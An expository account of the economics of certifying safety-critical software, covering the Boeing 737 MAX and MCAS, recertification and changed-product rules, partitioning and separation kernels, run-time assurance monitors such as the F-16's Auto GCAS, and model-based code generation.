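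In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf, 39 per cent of those who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four cases in the MAX programme in which such employees did not pass important information to the FAA, though not every case broke a rule.

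*Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (AIN, 2019) summarised an international panel's finding that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's proposed certification work properly. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) quoted the panel's finding that Boeing's submissions had not evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". The panel suggested reviewing whether the delegation arrangements could be less bureaucratic, because the existing ones might stifle necessary communication, but it did not reject delegation itself.

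### How a cost threshold distorts decisions

When a cost jumps at a threshold instead of rising gradually, a company may reject a safety feature that it values more than the feature's development cost. A company will normally add a feature if it values the benefit, v, more than the cost, c. If the feature also pushes the product over a threshold that brings an extra cost, J, the company will add it only if v is greater than c + J. Suppose a feature costs $20 million to develop and would trigger the $200 million discount on Southwest's firm orders. Boeing would add it only if it valued the benefit at more than $220 million, 11 times the development cost.

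Boeing's own contract increased the jump in cost at this threshold. If Boeing had instead promised $50,000 per aircraft for each extra hour of training, a two-hour simulator session would have cost it $20 million across 200 aircraft, which would still have been a reason to avoid training, but a weaker one.

A company can stay below a threshold by making its product simpler or safer, as regulators want, or by means that do not reduce the danger. It can assume that pilots will react quickly, which gives a failure a milder rating. It can also describe new software as part of an old system, or reuse an approved design so that fewer parts need a fresh assessment. Each choice may be legitimate, but the people judging its legitimacy often benefit from approving it, so small errors are likely to favour the cheaper option.

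Regulators use thresholds to concentrate limited staff on the most dangerous systems. Without them, the developer of a cabin light might have to produce as much evidence as the developer of a flight control system. The MAX case supports independent checks on the decisions that place a system above or below a threshold, particularly after a major redesign.

### Cost pressure or faulty hazard analysis

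On another reading of the MAX, cost had little to do with the failure. MCAS pushed the nose down when the sensor indicated a high angle of attack, as its detailed specification required. The mistakes were in the specification and in what Boeing told the FAA and pilots about MCAS. Testers who derive their expected results from a faulty requirement will confirm that the code implements the fault, so more structural coverage or traceability would probably not have prevented the crashes.

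A draft FAA review in February 2019 questioned assumptions about pilots but found that Boeing had complied with the regulations. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changed aircraft, but that the rule did not adequately address how several changes combine. It also warned that complying with every regulation does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe.

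The software met its specification, with two exceptions. The detailed behaviour of MCAS violated Boeing's broader requirement that it should "not interfere with dive recovery", and the broken alert was an ordinary software fault.

Cost pressure and faulty analysis can both be part of the explanation. Bad assumptions about pilots and sensors made MCAS dangerous, and the wish to avoid training costs gave Boeing's staff a reason to say less about the system to people who might have challenged those assumptions. The documents are strong evidence that this motive affected training and the way Boeing described MCAS, but they do not show that anyone skipped the new failure analysis to save money.

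They also do not show that the cost of meeting DO-178C was the main pressure. Boeing cut 2,000 hours of regression testing on the MAX's avionics in 2012, but that is about 13 person-months, less than 1 per cent of the hours Harpia spent on its fly-by-wire software. Pilot training and the choice between an old design and a new one involved larger sums.

### What Boeing saved and what it paid

The cost of the crashes far exceeded the savings. By January 2020 Boeing put it at nearly $19 billion, about 49 times the largest discount it could have owed Southwest and 2.7 times the $7 billion gap between the estimated costs of a new aircraft and an updated one. The MAX was still grounded that September, 18 months after the second crash. Southwest was reportedly losing $67,000 a day on each of its 34 grounded aircraft, or almost $2.3 million a day. In January 2020 Boeing also recommended the simulator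 training whose cost it had tried to avoid.

Boeing could have afforded the training. William Lazonick, an economist who has criticised the company, calculated that it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019.

In its January 2021 settlement with Boeing, the Justice Department set the criminal penalty at $243.6 million, the amount Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding full simulator training. If that training would have prevented the disaster, the saving was financially worth the risk only if the chance of a $19 billion loss was below about 1.3 per cent. Boeing's staff probably thought the chance was far lower. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a repair to MCAS the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the repair.

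### Reform, later versions and the courts

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. This requirement covers systems like MCAS, whatever the manufacturer calls them. The FAA must also approve each employee who acts on its behalf at a large manufacturer.

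From late December 2022, the act also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. The FAA had exempted the MAX from the modern rules on crew alerts, accepting Boeing's argument that a new system would be impractical and expensive. When the deadline arrived, Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions. Congress exempted the two models that month, on condition that Boeing add another source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, and fit these features to MAX aircraft already in service. Enforcing the deadline would have left pilots with different alerting systems within the MAX family, which Boeing argued would be a safety risk.

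The 2021 settlement came to about $2.5 billion, made up of the criminal penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for relatives of the crash victims. Some of the airline compensation may already be counted in the $19 billion. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury acquitted Forkner, the only person tried, in March 2022.

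The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had breached the settlement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States. A federal judge rejected the plea agreement that December. The department then negotiated a new agreement that required no guilty plea. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the criminal case at the department's request, over the objections of victims' relatives.

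## Why recertification cost keeps old technology in use

Reopening an approval is expensive however small the change, so developers rarely change approved software. Boeing's plan to delay fixing the 737 MAX's alert until a later release follows this logic. Developers have similar reasons to keep an old processor or aircraft design.

### What a one-line change triggers

In the ground-spoiler example, the software ignores signals shorter than 50 milliseconds. Suppose the spoilers rise a little late and an engineer wants to lower the limit to 30. The edit changes one number, but the team must first write a change impact analysis, which sets out what the change affects and what needs checking again. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) describes an analysis that identifies the approved version the team is starting from, the problem reports it will close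 and any new functions. The team then works through the software's level, tools, processor, settings, interfaces, requirements, design and code, including unedited parts that the change affects.

The spoiler engineers would look for other functions that use the same signal. If the brakes use it, a shorter limit might make them react to a false reading, so the brake engineers would have to study the change too. EASA lets the team verify only what the analysis shows to be necessary, but the team still needs evidence that everything else works as before. Even a small edit can alter the program's timing or move other code in memory, so engineers tend to rerun many old tests on the real flight computer and measure structural coverage again. The change then goes through the usual independent reviews, and the team updates the documents it submits to the authority. If the change could affect how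 the aircraft lands, the manufacturer may also need new flight tests.

Wölfl, Siegmund and colleagues, in *Generating Qualifiable Avionics Software*, quote a developer of the NH90 military helicopter who said a one-day fix took about two weeks, counting the time to find the fault and test on the flight hardware.

### Why developers bundle repairs

Suppose, using invented figures, that each release costs $500,000 plus $10,000 for each repair it contains. A repair released alone costs $510,000, while 20 repairs released together cost $35,000 each.

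Waiting also has a price, such as extra maintenance while the fault remains. Let F be the fixed cost of a release, n the number of new repairs each month, w the cost of delaying one repair by a month, and T the number of months between releases. The average repair waits T/2 months, so releases and waiting together cost this much a month:

F/T + w × n × T/2

The cheapest interval between releases, in months, is √(2F/(w × n)), where F is the fixed cost of a release, w is the cost of delaying one repair by a month, and n is the number of new repairs each month. With two new repairs a month and a delay cost of $5,000, a certified developer with a fixed cost of $500,000 should release every ten months, while a commercial team with a fixed cost of $5,000 should release every month. The average repair therefore waits five months at the certified developer and two weeks at the commercial team.

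The formula leaves out losses to other people. A developer who counts only its own losses will wait too long to fix a fault that endangers passengers, which is one reason regulators can order urgent repairs. Large releases also make faults harder to trace, because a fault that appears after a release with 20 changes could come from any of them.

This schedule works poorly for security flaws because the risk from a flaw can rise sharply overnight when someone publishes it. In the example, a flaw found just after a release would go unfixed for ten months. Paying for a separate release would make sense to the developer only if the delay cost more than about $50,000 a month.

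Manufacturers must now consider cybersecurity when they change an approved aircraft, which adds work. AIA (2022), the trade association for US aerospace manufacturers, found that the guidance on analysing security changes in the industry document DO-326A did not fit the established processes for systems, software and hardware. A team may therefore have to work out what one patch affects twice. The association's members pay for this duplication, so they have an interest in removing it. Where a system has few outside connections, restricting access until the next release may be a reasonable alternative to patching it immediately.

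### Old software under old guidance

EASA also lets developers keep modifying approved software under the version of DO-178 that applied at its original approval, even the first version from 1982. The developer must still be able to use the old plans, processes and development environment, and may not claim that the software meets DO-178C. It may use formal methods or model-based development only if EASA has already accepted its process on an earlier certified project. A developer that does not meet all these conditions must move all its processes to DO-178C. This arrangement saves money, but it also gives companies a reason to keep an old compiler, and the computers that run it, working for decades.

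Companies may write new software under their DO-178B processes, provided those processes have no known deficiencies and the companies make no significant changes to the processes or tools. Moving to DO-178C is probably not very expensive for a well-organised company, since DO-178C added only five objectives at level A. But the move takes staff time and adds no function that a customer would pay for.

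New verification methods face another obstacle. A developer may propose an alternative to a required method if it serves the same intent, but Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that DO-178B seldom states the intent. MC/DC, for example, tests the code, exposes code that should not be there, and forces the team to write very detailed requirements. A better testing method might serve only the first purpose, and the applicant cannot be sure which purposes the regulator cares about.

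Regulators also give credit for approved software that stays unchanged. EASA accepts the original approval as a basis for installing unmodified software in another aircraft if its software level is high enough and the applicant has dealt with safety problems from its service record. Since 2004 the FAA's AC 20-148 has offered similar credit for reusable components such as operating systems. The FAA gives the supplier an acceptance letter, and later customers can rely on much of the evidence from the first project. This makes proven software cheaper to use but discourages improvements, because the supplier must update the evidence and persuade each customer to take the new version.

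### Processors that go out of production

A chip maker may stop producing a processor while the aircraft that uses it still has decades of production and service ahead. The maker will often accept a final order, called a last-time purchase, so that customers can store the chips. A company that builds 50 aircraft a year with two of the chips in each needs 1,500 chips for 15 years, or 1,800 if it adds 20% for spares. At an invented price of $200 each, the 1,800 chips cost $360,000, less than one software release in the earlier example. Changing the processor would cost far more than a release, because it brings new machine code, new timing and usually a new compiler, and the team has to repeat most of its tests on the new hardware. The stored chips only postpone that work, and they run out early if the aircraft sells better than planned.

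The replacement is also likely to be a multicore processor, which has several computing units on one chip. Programs on different cores compete for the same memory and can slow each other down, so engineers struggle to show how long a critical task will take in the worst case. Dual-core chips reached ordinary PCs in 2005, but software specialists from the aviation authorities published their position paper on multicore processors, CAST-32A, in 2016. Formal guidance followed from EASA in 2022 (AMC 20-193) and from the FAA in 2024 (AC 20-193).

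Applicants could negotiate terms for each project without waiting for the formal guidance. But they could not be sure in advance what evidence would be enough, which gave them a reason to keep using single-core chips or to switch off all but one core. Part of the delay was reasonable, since interference between cores is a hard technical problem as well as a regulatory one.

Railways can reuse checked data in a similar way. Britain's Solid State Interlocking, a computer system that prevents conflicting train routes, entered service at Leamington Spa in 1985. Its successors, Smartlock and Westlock, accept data in its format and work with its trackside equipment. A railway can therefore replace the central computer without rewriting and rechecking the rules for every junction. The successors were probably made compatible partly to avoid that work and the cost of new trackside equipment.

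### New aircraft on old certificates

For a whole aircraft, the equivalent choice is between applying for a new type certificate, the authority's approval of a design, and amending an existing one. Section 21.19 of the US aviation regulations requires a new certificate when a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance for substantially the whole aircraft. Section 21.101, known as the changed product rule, covers smaller changes. Its current text is in the eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. The change and the areas it affects must meet the rules in force on the date of the application, but the manufacturer may use older rules in these cases:

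- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part of the aircraft in question.
- Meeting the newest rule would add little to safety or would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification.

The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) says the agency introduced the rule because manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing old ones. The original wording appeared to cover the entire changed product. A 2012 amendment limited the rule's requirements to the change and the areas it affects. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) says this had always been the agency's intention and practice.

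The Boeing 737 shows how long a certificate can last. The FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet A16WE* (2005) dates the approval of the 737-100 to 15 December 1967. The European data sheet, reissued in December 2025 (EASA, 2025), lists 14 models on one certificate, from the 737-100 to the 737-8200. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 by another amendment, more than 58 years after it approved the first model. That review took almost a decade, so amending a certificate is not always quick.

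Other manufacturers have also made large changes to aircraft under existing certificates. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Final Report* (2024), which industry members wrote at the FAA's request, notes that Airbus raised the weight and thrust of its single-aisle aircraft by about 30 per cent without a new certificate, and that the thrust of Piper's J-3 Cub rose 188 per cent under a single certificate. The committee also found that thin guidance had led to inconsistent decisions, and that some applicants and regulators had not considered section 21.19 at all.

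The definition of a significant change affects which technology a manufacturer chooses. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) proposes these classifications for helicopters:

| Change | Proposed classification |
|---|---|
| From separate avionics units to a highly integrated system | Significant |
| From one integrated avionics system to another | Not significant |
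| From separate electromechanical displays to separate electronic ones | Not significant |
| Voice-activated controls | Significant |
| Avionics or flight-deck software update | Not significant if the pilots' interface and the verification methods stay the same |

A manufacturer can keep replacing separate units under older rules, but faces the newest rules when it integrates them. Regulators have a good reason for the difference, because a fault in an integrated system can spread between functions, but the difference makes the newer architecture more expensive to adopt.

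Small changes can also add up, so that five successive weight increases of 9 per cent leave an aircraft 54 per cent heavier. An international group of aviation authorities therefore proposed judging whether an aircraft needs a new certificate by comparing it with a fixed reference design. The committee generally opposed this. In 2026 it offered a compromise and warned that a strict version could have large commercial consequences and prevent planned safety improvements. All 22 members who voted supported the addendum, six of them with comments or exceptions, but they represented manufacturers and their trade associations.

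After the MAX crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the FAA to consider whether aircraft like the MAX should need entirely new certificates, FlightGlobal reported. The FAA (2026) is proposing to modernise its airliner and engine rules, which it expects will make certification cheaper and faster for new and changed products. The proposal would weaken the incentive to extend old designs only if it reduced the cost of certifying new designs by more than the cost of certifying changed ones.

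### When staying put is sensible

Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He credits part of this record to slow change. Aircraft designs advance in steps 10 or 20 years apart, which gives the industry time to learn from accidents and update its standards.

Long service also provides evidence that testing cannot. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 20 years, they accumulate 300 million hours. If the software never fails dangerously in those hours, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of dangerous failures is below one in 100 million hours. That limit is ten times higher than the level A target, but far lower than any test programme could show. The hours count towards a changed version only as far as the impact analysis shows that the old parts still behave the same way. They provide little evidence about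 new functions, such as MCAS on the MAX.

A repair can therefore do more harm than good. Suppose a known fault would cause one accident in 100 million flight hours, and a faulty repair would cause one in 10 million. If 2 per cent of repairs are faulty, making the repair cuts the expected rate from 10 accidents per billion hours to two. If 20 per cent are faulty, it doubles the rate to 20. A company that postpones the repair in the first case is probably doing so to save money, but in the second case postponing is safer. The company could tell which case applies from its own problem reports, if they record how often past changes introduced faults and how serious those were. Reasons engineers wrote down when they postponed a repair would also be better evidence than explanations they gave after an accident.

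Europe issued formal multicore guidance in 2022, two years before the United States. If the lack of formal guidance was holding multicore chips back, European projects should have adopted them sooner after 2022 than similar American ones. Comparing the two would be another test, but a rough one, because both sides had been able to use CAST-32A since 2016 and many aircraft need approval from both authorities.

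## Partitioning and small certified cores

Developers can avoid part of the cost of approval, and of reopening it, by separating critical code from other code. Suppose the computer that runs the ground-spoiler software at level A also runs a maintenance-logging program, which would be level D by itself. If the two programs share memory, a fault in the logging program could overwrite the value that records whether the crew has armed the spoilers. The logging program could then contribute to a catastrophic failure, so DO-178C requires level A for both. Without separation, every program on a shared computer must meet the strictest level that any of them requires.

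For decades aircraft makers separated functions by giving each one its own computer. An FAA handbook describes integrating such systems as fairly simple work, mostly compiling a program and loading it onto its hardware. But every computer adds weight, wiring and power consumption. Newer aircraft use integrated modular avionics, in which a few shared computers host many functions and partitioning software keeps them separate. DO-178C assigns the partitioning software the highest software level of any program it separates.

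### Memory, time and messages

Many of these computers follow ARINC 653, an industry specification for operating systems that run each application in its own partition. Wind River's *Safety-Critical Software Development for Integrated Modular Avionics* (2022) lists the Boeing 787's Common Core System among the users of the company's ARINC 653 product. According to Cheptsov and Khoroshilov's *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (2023), the specification's design choices include isolated memory, resources that developers allocate in advance, and one-way ports.

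Hardware in the processor enforces the memory rule by checking every address a program uses against a table that only the operating system can change. If the maintenance log tries to write to the spoiler software's memory, the hardware blocks the write and the operating system can stop or restart the log.

The operating system gives each partition a fixed slot of processor time. In a hypothetical 50-millisecond cycle, the spoiler software gets 10 milliseconds, a brake-temperature program 20 and the maintenance log 20. If the log gets stuck in a loop, a timer returns control to the operating system at the end of the log's slot, and the spoiler software still runs on time. Fixed slots waste capacity, however, because the spoiler software might normally finish in 3 milliseconds, and no other partition can use the remaining 7, which are 14 per cent of the processor's time.

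Partitions exchange data only through ports that the developers define before flight. The log can receive the spoilers' position through a port but cannot send a command back. Some ports keep only the latest message and flag it when it is too old, so the receiver can tell that the sender has stopped.

Sharing a computer makes integration harder. The suppliers of the computer, the operating system and the applications have to agree on memory, timetable and messages, and the company that integrates them has to show that the final configuration is correct. A wrong entry in the timetable could deprive the spoiler software of processor time, just as a fault in the logging software could.

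### Freedom from interference and decomposition in cars

ISO 26262 defines freedom from interference as the absence of faults that spread from one component to another and break a safety requirement. Developers have to consider interference through memory, timing and the exchange of information. A message may arrive late, twice or not at all, so safety-related messages usually carry a checksum and a counter. Components with different ASILs that are free from interference can share a processor, and each keeps its own level.

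Decomposition lowers the level of components that do matter to safety. Designers assign one safety requirement to two components, either of which could satisfy it alone. An ASIL D requirement may become two at ASIL B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM (ordinary quality management with no special safety measures). The table uses the planning multipliers that Solcept quotes and assumes that each of the two components is as large as the original.

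| Arrangement | Effort, with ordinary development as 1 |
|---|---|
| One component at ASIL D | 10 or more |
| ASIL B and ASIL B | 4–8 |
| ASIL C and ASIL A | 6.5–11 |
| ASIL D and QM | 11 or more |

On these figures, two components at ASIL B can cost less than one at ASIL D, although the team must still integrate and test the pair to ASIL D. Splitting a requirement between ASIL D and QM saves money only if the ASIL D component is small. If it is a tenth of the size of the QM component, the total falls to about 2.

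The two components must also be independent, which is stricter than freedom from interference because it rules out common causes of failure as well as faults that spread from one component to the other. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket lost both of its inertial reference computers within a fraction of a second because they ran the same software, which failed on the same input. Independence therefore usually requires different designs, and often different teams, which reduces the saving.

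### What separation saves

Building a 200,000-line program entirely to level A would take 320,000 hours at 1.6 hours a line, which is close to Harpia's rate. If only 20,000 lines are critical and the other 180,000 need only level D, at 0.2 hours a line, the total is 32,000 + 36,000 = 68,000 hours, plus the work of separating the two parts.

In general, let N be the number of lines, p the critical share, a and d the hours per line at levels A and D, and S the cost of separation. Building everything to level A costs N × a. Splitting the program costs N × p × a + N × (1 − p) × d + S. Splitting is cheaper when

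S < N × (1 − p) × (a − d)

With the figures above, the break-even cost of separation is 280,000 × (1 − p) hours.

| Critical share | Hours when split, before separation | Break-even cost of separation, hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54,000 | 266,000 |
| 10% | 68,000 | 252,000 |
| 25% | 110,000 | 210,000 |
| 50% | 180,000 | 140,000 |
| 90% | 292,000 | 28,000 |

A rough value for S is the cost of a separation kernel, a small operating system that does little except keep partitions apart. Heiser (2023), in *Formal Verification and seL4*, quotes a rule of thumb from the vendor Green Hills Software of $1,000 a line at a very high security grade. He gives $400 a line for seL4, a kernel he helped develop and whose code his colleagues proved correct. For 8,700 lines, the size of seL4, these rates give $3.5 million to $8.7 million, or 35,000 to 87,000 hours at an assumed $100 an hour. Both rates are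 security figures from people with an interest in promoting their own kernels, and they exclude integration.

Even if the company in the example had to build its own kernel, it would save money as long as less than about 70 to 88 per cent of its code was critical. A smaller project might not, because a program with a tenth of its code critical needs about 28,000 to 69,000 lines to recover the cost of a kernel. Most companies buy a kernel, which spreads the cost over many customers.

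The table probably overstates the saving, because a maintenance log is easier to write than flight-control software even at level A. Dividing the level A rate by Harpia's complexity multiplier of 1.34 gives about 1.2 hours a line for the non-critical code. The saving at a 10 per cent share then falls from 252,000 hours to about 179,000.

The critical share also tends to grow during a project, when critical code starts to depend on something outside its partition. If the spoiler software takes wheel speed from a level D program, the team must either raise that program to level A or add a level A check on the data. Every 1,000 lines that move from level D to level A add 1,400 hours, so doubling the critical code from 20,000 to 40,000 lines raises the total from 68,000 to 96,000 hours.

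Partitioning can also make later changes cheaper, because a change to the log should not require new tests of the spoiler software. Cutting the fixed cost of a release from $500,000 to $125,000 would shorten the best release interval from ten months to five, by the earlier formula.

### Monitors for code that is too complex to certify

Partitioning lowers the cost of code that has little to do with safety, but it does not help when the critical function is itself large or complex, such as a machine-learning autopilot. Engineers sometimes pair such a function with a small monitor and a simple backup, and certify only the monitor and backup. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name of this design, the Simplex architecture, to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues.

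The title of Nagarajan and colleagues' paper refers to an aircraft standard from ASTM, a US standards organisation, that uses the term run-time assurance for this approach. The complex function proposes a command. A safety monitor uses checked sensor data to decide whether the aircraft is still within safe limits. If it is, a switch passes the command on. If not, the switch hands control to a recovery function, such as one that returns the aircraft to level flight.

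The checks on incoming data, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all be built to the level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a 100,000-line autopilot required level A, building it would take 160,000 hours at the earlier rates. A 10,000-line monitor and backup at level A would take 16,000 hours, and the autopilot at level D another 20,000. The regulator decides whether level D is enough for the autopilot. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that the method does not remove the need for some confidence in the complex function.

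Savings on later changes may matter more than the initial saving. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the monitor does not get harder as the complex function grows, and that developers do not have to repeat the verification when the function changes. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lists lower cost and schedule burdens among the benefits for this reason, though as an aim rather than a measured result.

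The hard part is deciding when to intervene. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not yet hit anything, but no controller can save it, as Hobbs and colleagues note. The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. For a car at speed v with braking deceleration b and a reaction delay t, that means a distance to the wall of at least

v × t + v²/(2b)

At 30 metres a second, a vehicle with a delay of 0.2 seconds that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 81 metres to stop. On a wet road, where it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 119. A monitor that uses a single stopping distance will interrupt the driver needlessly on dry roads if it is set for wet ones, or act too late in the rain if it is set for dry ones.

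ASTM's standard addresses such limits by requiring, for every condition in which the complex function may operate, a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery function that can handle it. Developers either fill any gaps or forbid operation in those conditions, so a limited recovery function restricts what the aircraft may do.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that checks the backup's commands for safety during operation, so the backup need not be verified in advance. In the case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands. This design allows more capable backups, but the safety case then depends on the run-time check.

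### Automatic recovery on the F-16

The best-known system of this kind in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, supervises human pilots. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

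Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the figures at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The counts are close, but both pages are undated and both organisations helped develop the system. The US Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing upgrades.

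With 1,670 successes and no failures in the tests, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one recovery in 560 would fail. Suppose an unassured autopilot misbehaved dangerously once in 10,000 flight hours. To reach the level A target of one catastrophe in a billion hours, the monitor and backup could fail only once in 100,000 interventions, and showing that by testing alone would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. The case for such a system therefore has to rest mainly on the monitor being simple enough to verify thoroughly.

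A newer system works by blending commands instead of switching between them. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it on the X-62A, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The computer calculates how much margin the aircraft would keep if it began its backup manoeuvre now, and mixes the two sets of commands accordingly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup

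The weight λ is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 when no margin is left. The backup was a level 180-degree turn. At 200 metres a second and a 60-degree bank, the turn has a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, so an aircraft heading straight for a forbidden zone must start turning at least that far away.

Pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the system completed all 14 test points in five flights. In the g-force test, the measured load exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g, even though no overshoot was possible in the simplified model of the aircraft. The excess was harmless, but it shows why a mathematical guarantee needs a margin for the difference between the model and the real aircraft. A human flew the aircraft in every test, so the flights tested the monitor but not its supervision of an AI pilot.

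### Where separation fails

A timetable for one processor core does not control what happens on the others. Cores often share a cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Suppose the spoiler software makes 10,000 memory reads that take 5 nanoseconds each from the cache and 100 from main memory. If a program on another core keeps filling the cache with its own data, the reads could take up to 1 millisecond instead of 0.05, even though neither program has touched the other's memory or exceeded its allotted time. Engineers can reserve part of the cache, limit each core's memory traffic or allow for the slowest case, but each of these gives up some of the chip's speed. Heiser's 2023 account of seL4 lists multicore operation and timing channels among the things seL4's proofs did not yet cover.

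Partitioning does not stop a program from receiving wrong data, because a port can deliver an incorrect value intact and on time. A partition around MCAS, for example, would still have let the faulty sensor's readings through. The receiving program has to check whether the data are plausible, usually by comparing independent sources.

Developers can also classify a function wrongly, as Boeing did with MCAS. Partitioning makes such mistakes more expensive, because the whole saving depends on the classification. If the team in the example found late in the project that a tenth of its level D code belonged at level A, redoing those 18,000 lines would take about 28,800 hours, adding 42 per cent to the original 68,000. Because late rework is so expensive, everyone involved has a reason to defend the original rating.

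Some hazards arise even when every component meets its specification. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a shifting wind, touching down first on one main wheel. The spoiler logic required either weight on both main wheels or fast enough wheel spin, and the wheels were skimming on water. The spoilers and reverse thrust came on about nine seconds late, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Partitioning the spoiler software from other programs would not have helped, because the fault lay in how the logic, the weather and the landing technique combined, which only an analysis of the whole aircraft could find.

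### The separation kernel protection profile

The US government tried to certify separation kernels as reusable products. The National Security Agency, which runs the US scheme for such evaluations, published the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), which set security requirements for kernels that would keep data of different secrecy levels apart, even under attack. In 2008, Green Hills' INTEGRITY-178B passed evaluation on fairly simple hardware at EAL6+, near the top of the seven-grade Common Criteria scale.

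The NSA then tried to use the same kernel to isolate several virtual machines on an ordinary desktop computer, hoping to reuse the existing evidence. According to Heiser, the agency concluded in March 2010 that validation on commodity hardware was infeasible because the hardware was too complex. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* cites difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" on such platforms. The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011.

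The small kernel's guarantee depends on everything beneath it. On a desktop machine, that includes firmware, the graphics processor, and devices that can write directly to memory, bypassing the checks that apply to programs. A network card that can do this could break the guarantee even if the kernel were perfect, unless other hardware restricts the card. The evidence for the simple platform covered little of this, so moving the kernel meant redoing much of the argument.

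Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) reported that suppliers disagreed about what the withdrawal meant. A spokesman for SYSGO, a German competitor, said nobody had maintained the certificates since 2011, as far as the company knew. Green Hills replied that its kernel had no publicly listed vulnerabilities and that it still produced evidence to the same standard for customers who needed it. Each company was promoting its own product. The NSA still called separation kernels a "sound design choice" in principle, but said it would assess a whole system in its context instead of certifying the operating system alone.

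### Central computers in cars

Carmakers now face a similar problem on a larger scale, because they are moving functions from dozens of small control units to a few powerful computers. BMW's iX3, unveiled in September 2025, has four of these computers, one each for driving dynamics, automated driving, infotainment, and basic functions such as locking and climate control. This still keeps the most critical functions on separate hardware from the entertainment system.

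Carmakers that put functions of different safety levels on one chip commonly use a hypervisor, which divides the chip into several virtual computers. One runs Android or Linux for maps and music, and another runs a certified operating system for the instruments. Solcept suggests 125 to 500 hours per 1,000 lines at ASIL A and B. At that rate, 50,000 lines of instrument software would take 6,250 to 25,000 hours. Developing 10 million lines of infotainment code to the same standard would take 1.25 million to 5 million hours, which would be prohibitively expensive.

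Some displays also use a small certified program to check what the infotainment software draws. The infotainment software draws the whole screen, including the brake warning symbol, and the certified program compares a checksum of the symbol's pixels with the expected value. If they differ, it can show the warning another way or blank the display. The large graphics program can then stay at QM, provided the checker works and the driver notices the substitute warning or blank screen.

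The large cores in automotive chips share caches and memory, which makes their timing hard to guarantee. Designers therefore often put the functions with the strictest safety requirements on a separate group of simple cores with their own memory, sometimes called a safety island, which runs the same calculation on two cores and compares the results. This adds silicon to every car, but developers don't have to show how the large cores behave under every possible load.

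## Model-based development and code generation

Partitioning reduces the amount of code that needs strict assurance, and developers can also reduce the work on each remaining line by letting a tool write it. In model-based development, engineers describe the software as an executable model, usually a diagram of connected blocks, and a code generator translates the model into source code. If the generator has passed tool qualification, a process for showing that its output is reliable, developers don't have to check the source code against the model.

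Wölfl and colleagues describe Simulink and SCADE as the de facto standard for this work in avionics. MathWorks makes Simulink. Esterel Technologies developed SCADE, and Ansys, an engineering software company, later took it over. Most of the published savings figures come from these companies or their customers.

### From a diagram to flight code

In the ground-spoiler example, an engineer would draw an "or" block that joins the two ground signals and an "and" block that combines the result with the crew's arming switch. Another block on each ground signal would ignore anything shorter than 50 milliseconds. The generated program runs in fixed cycles, each time reading the inputs, working through the blocks and sending out the result. SCADE checks the diagram before generating code and produces none if, for example, a block's output depends on itself within the same cycle.

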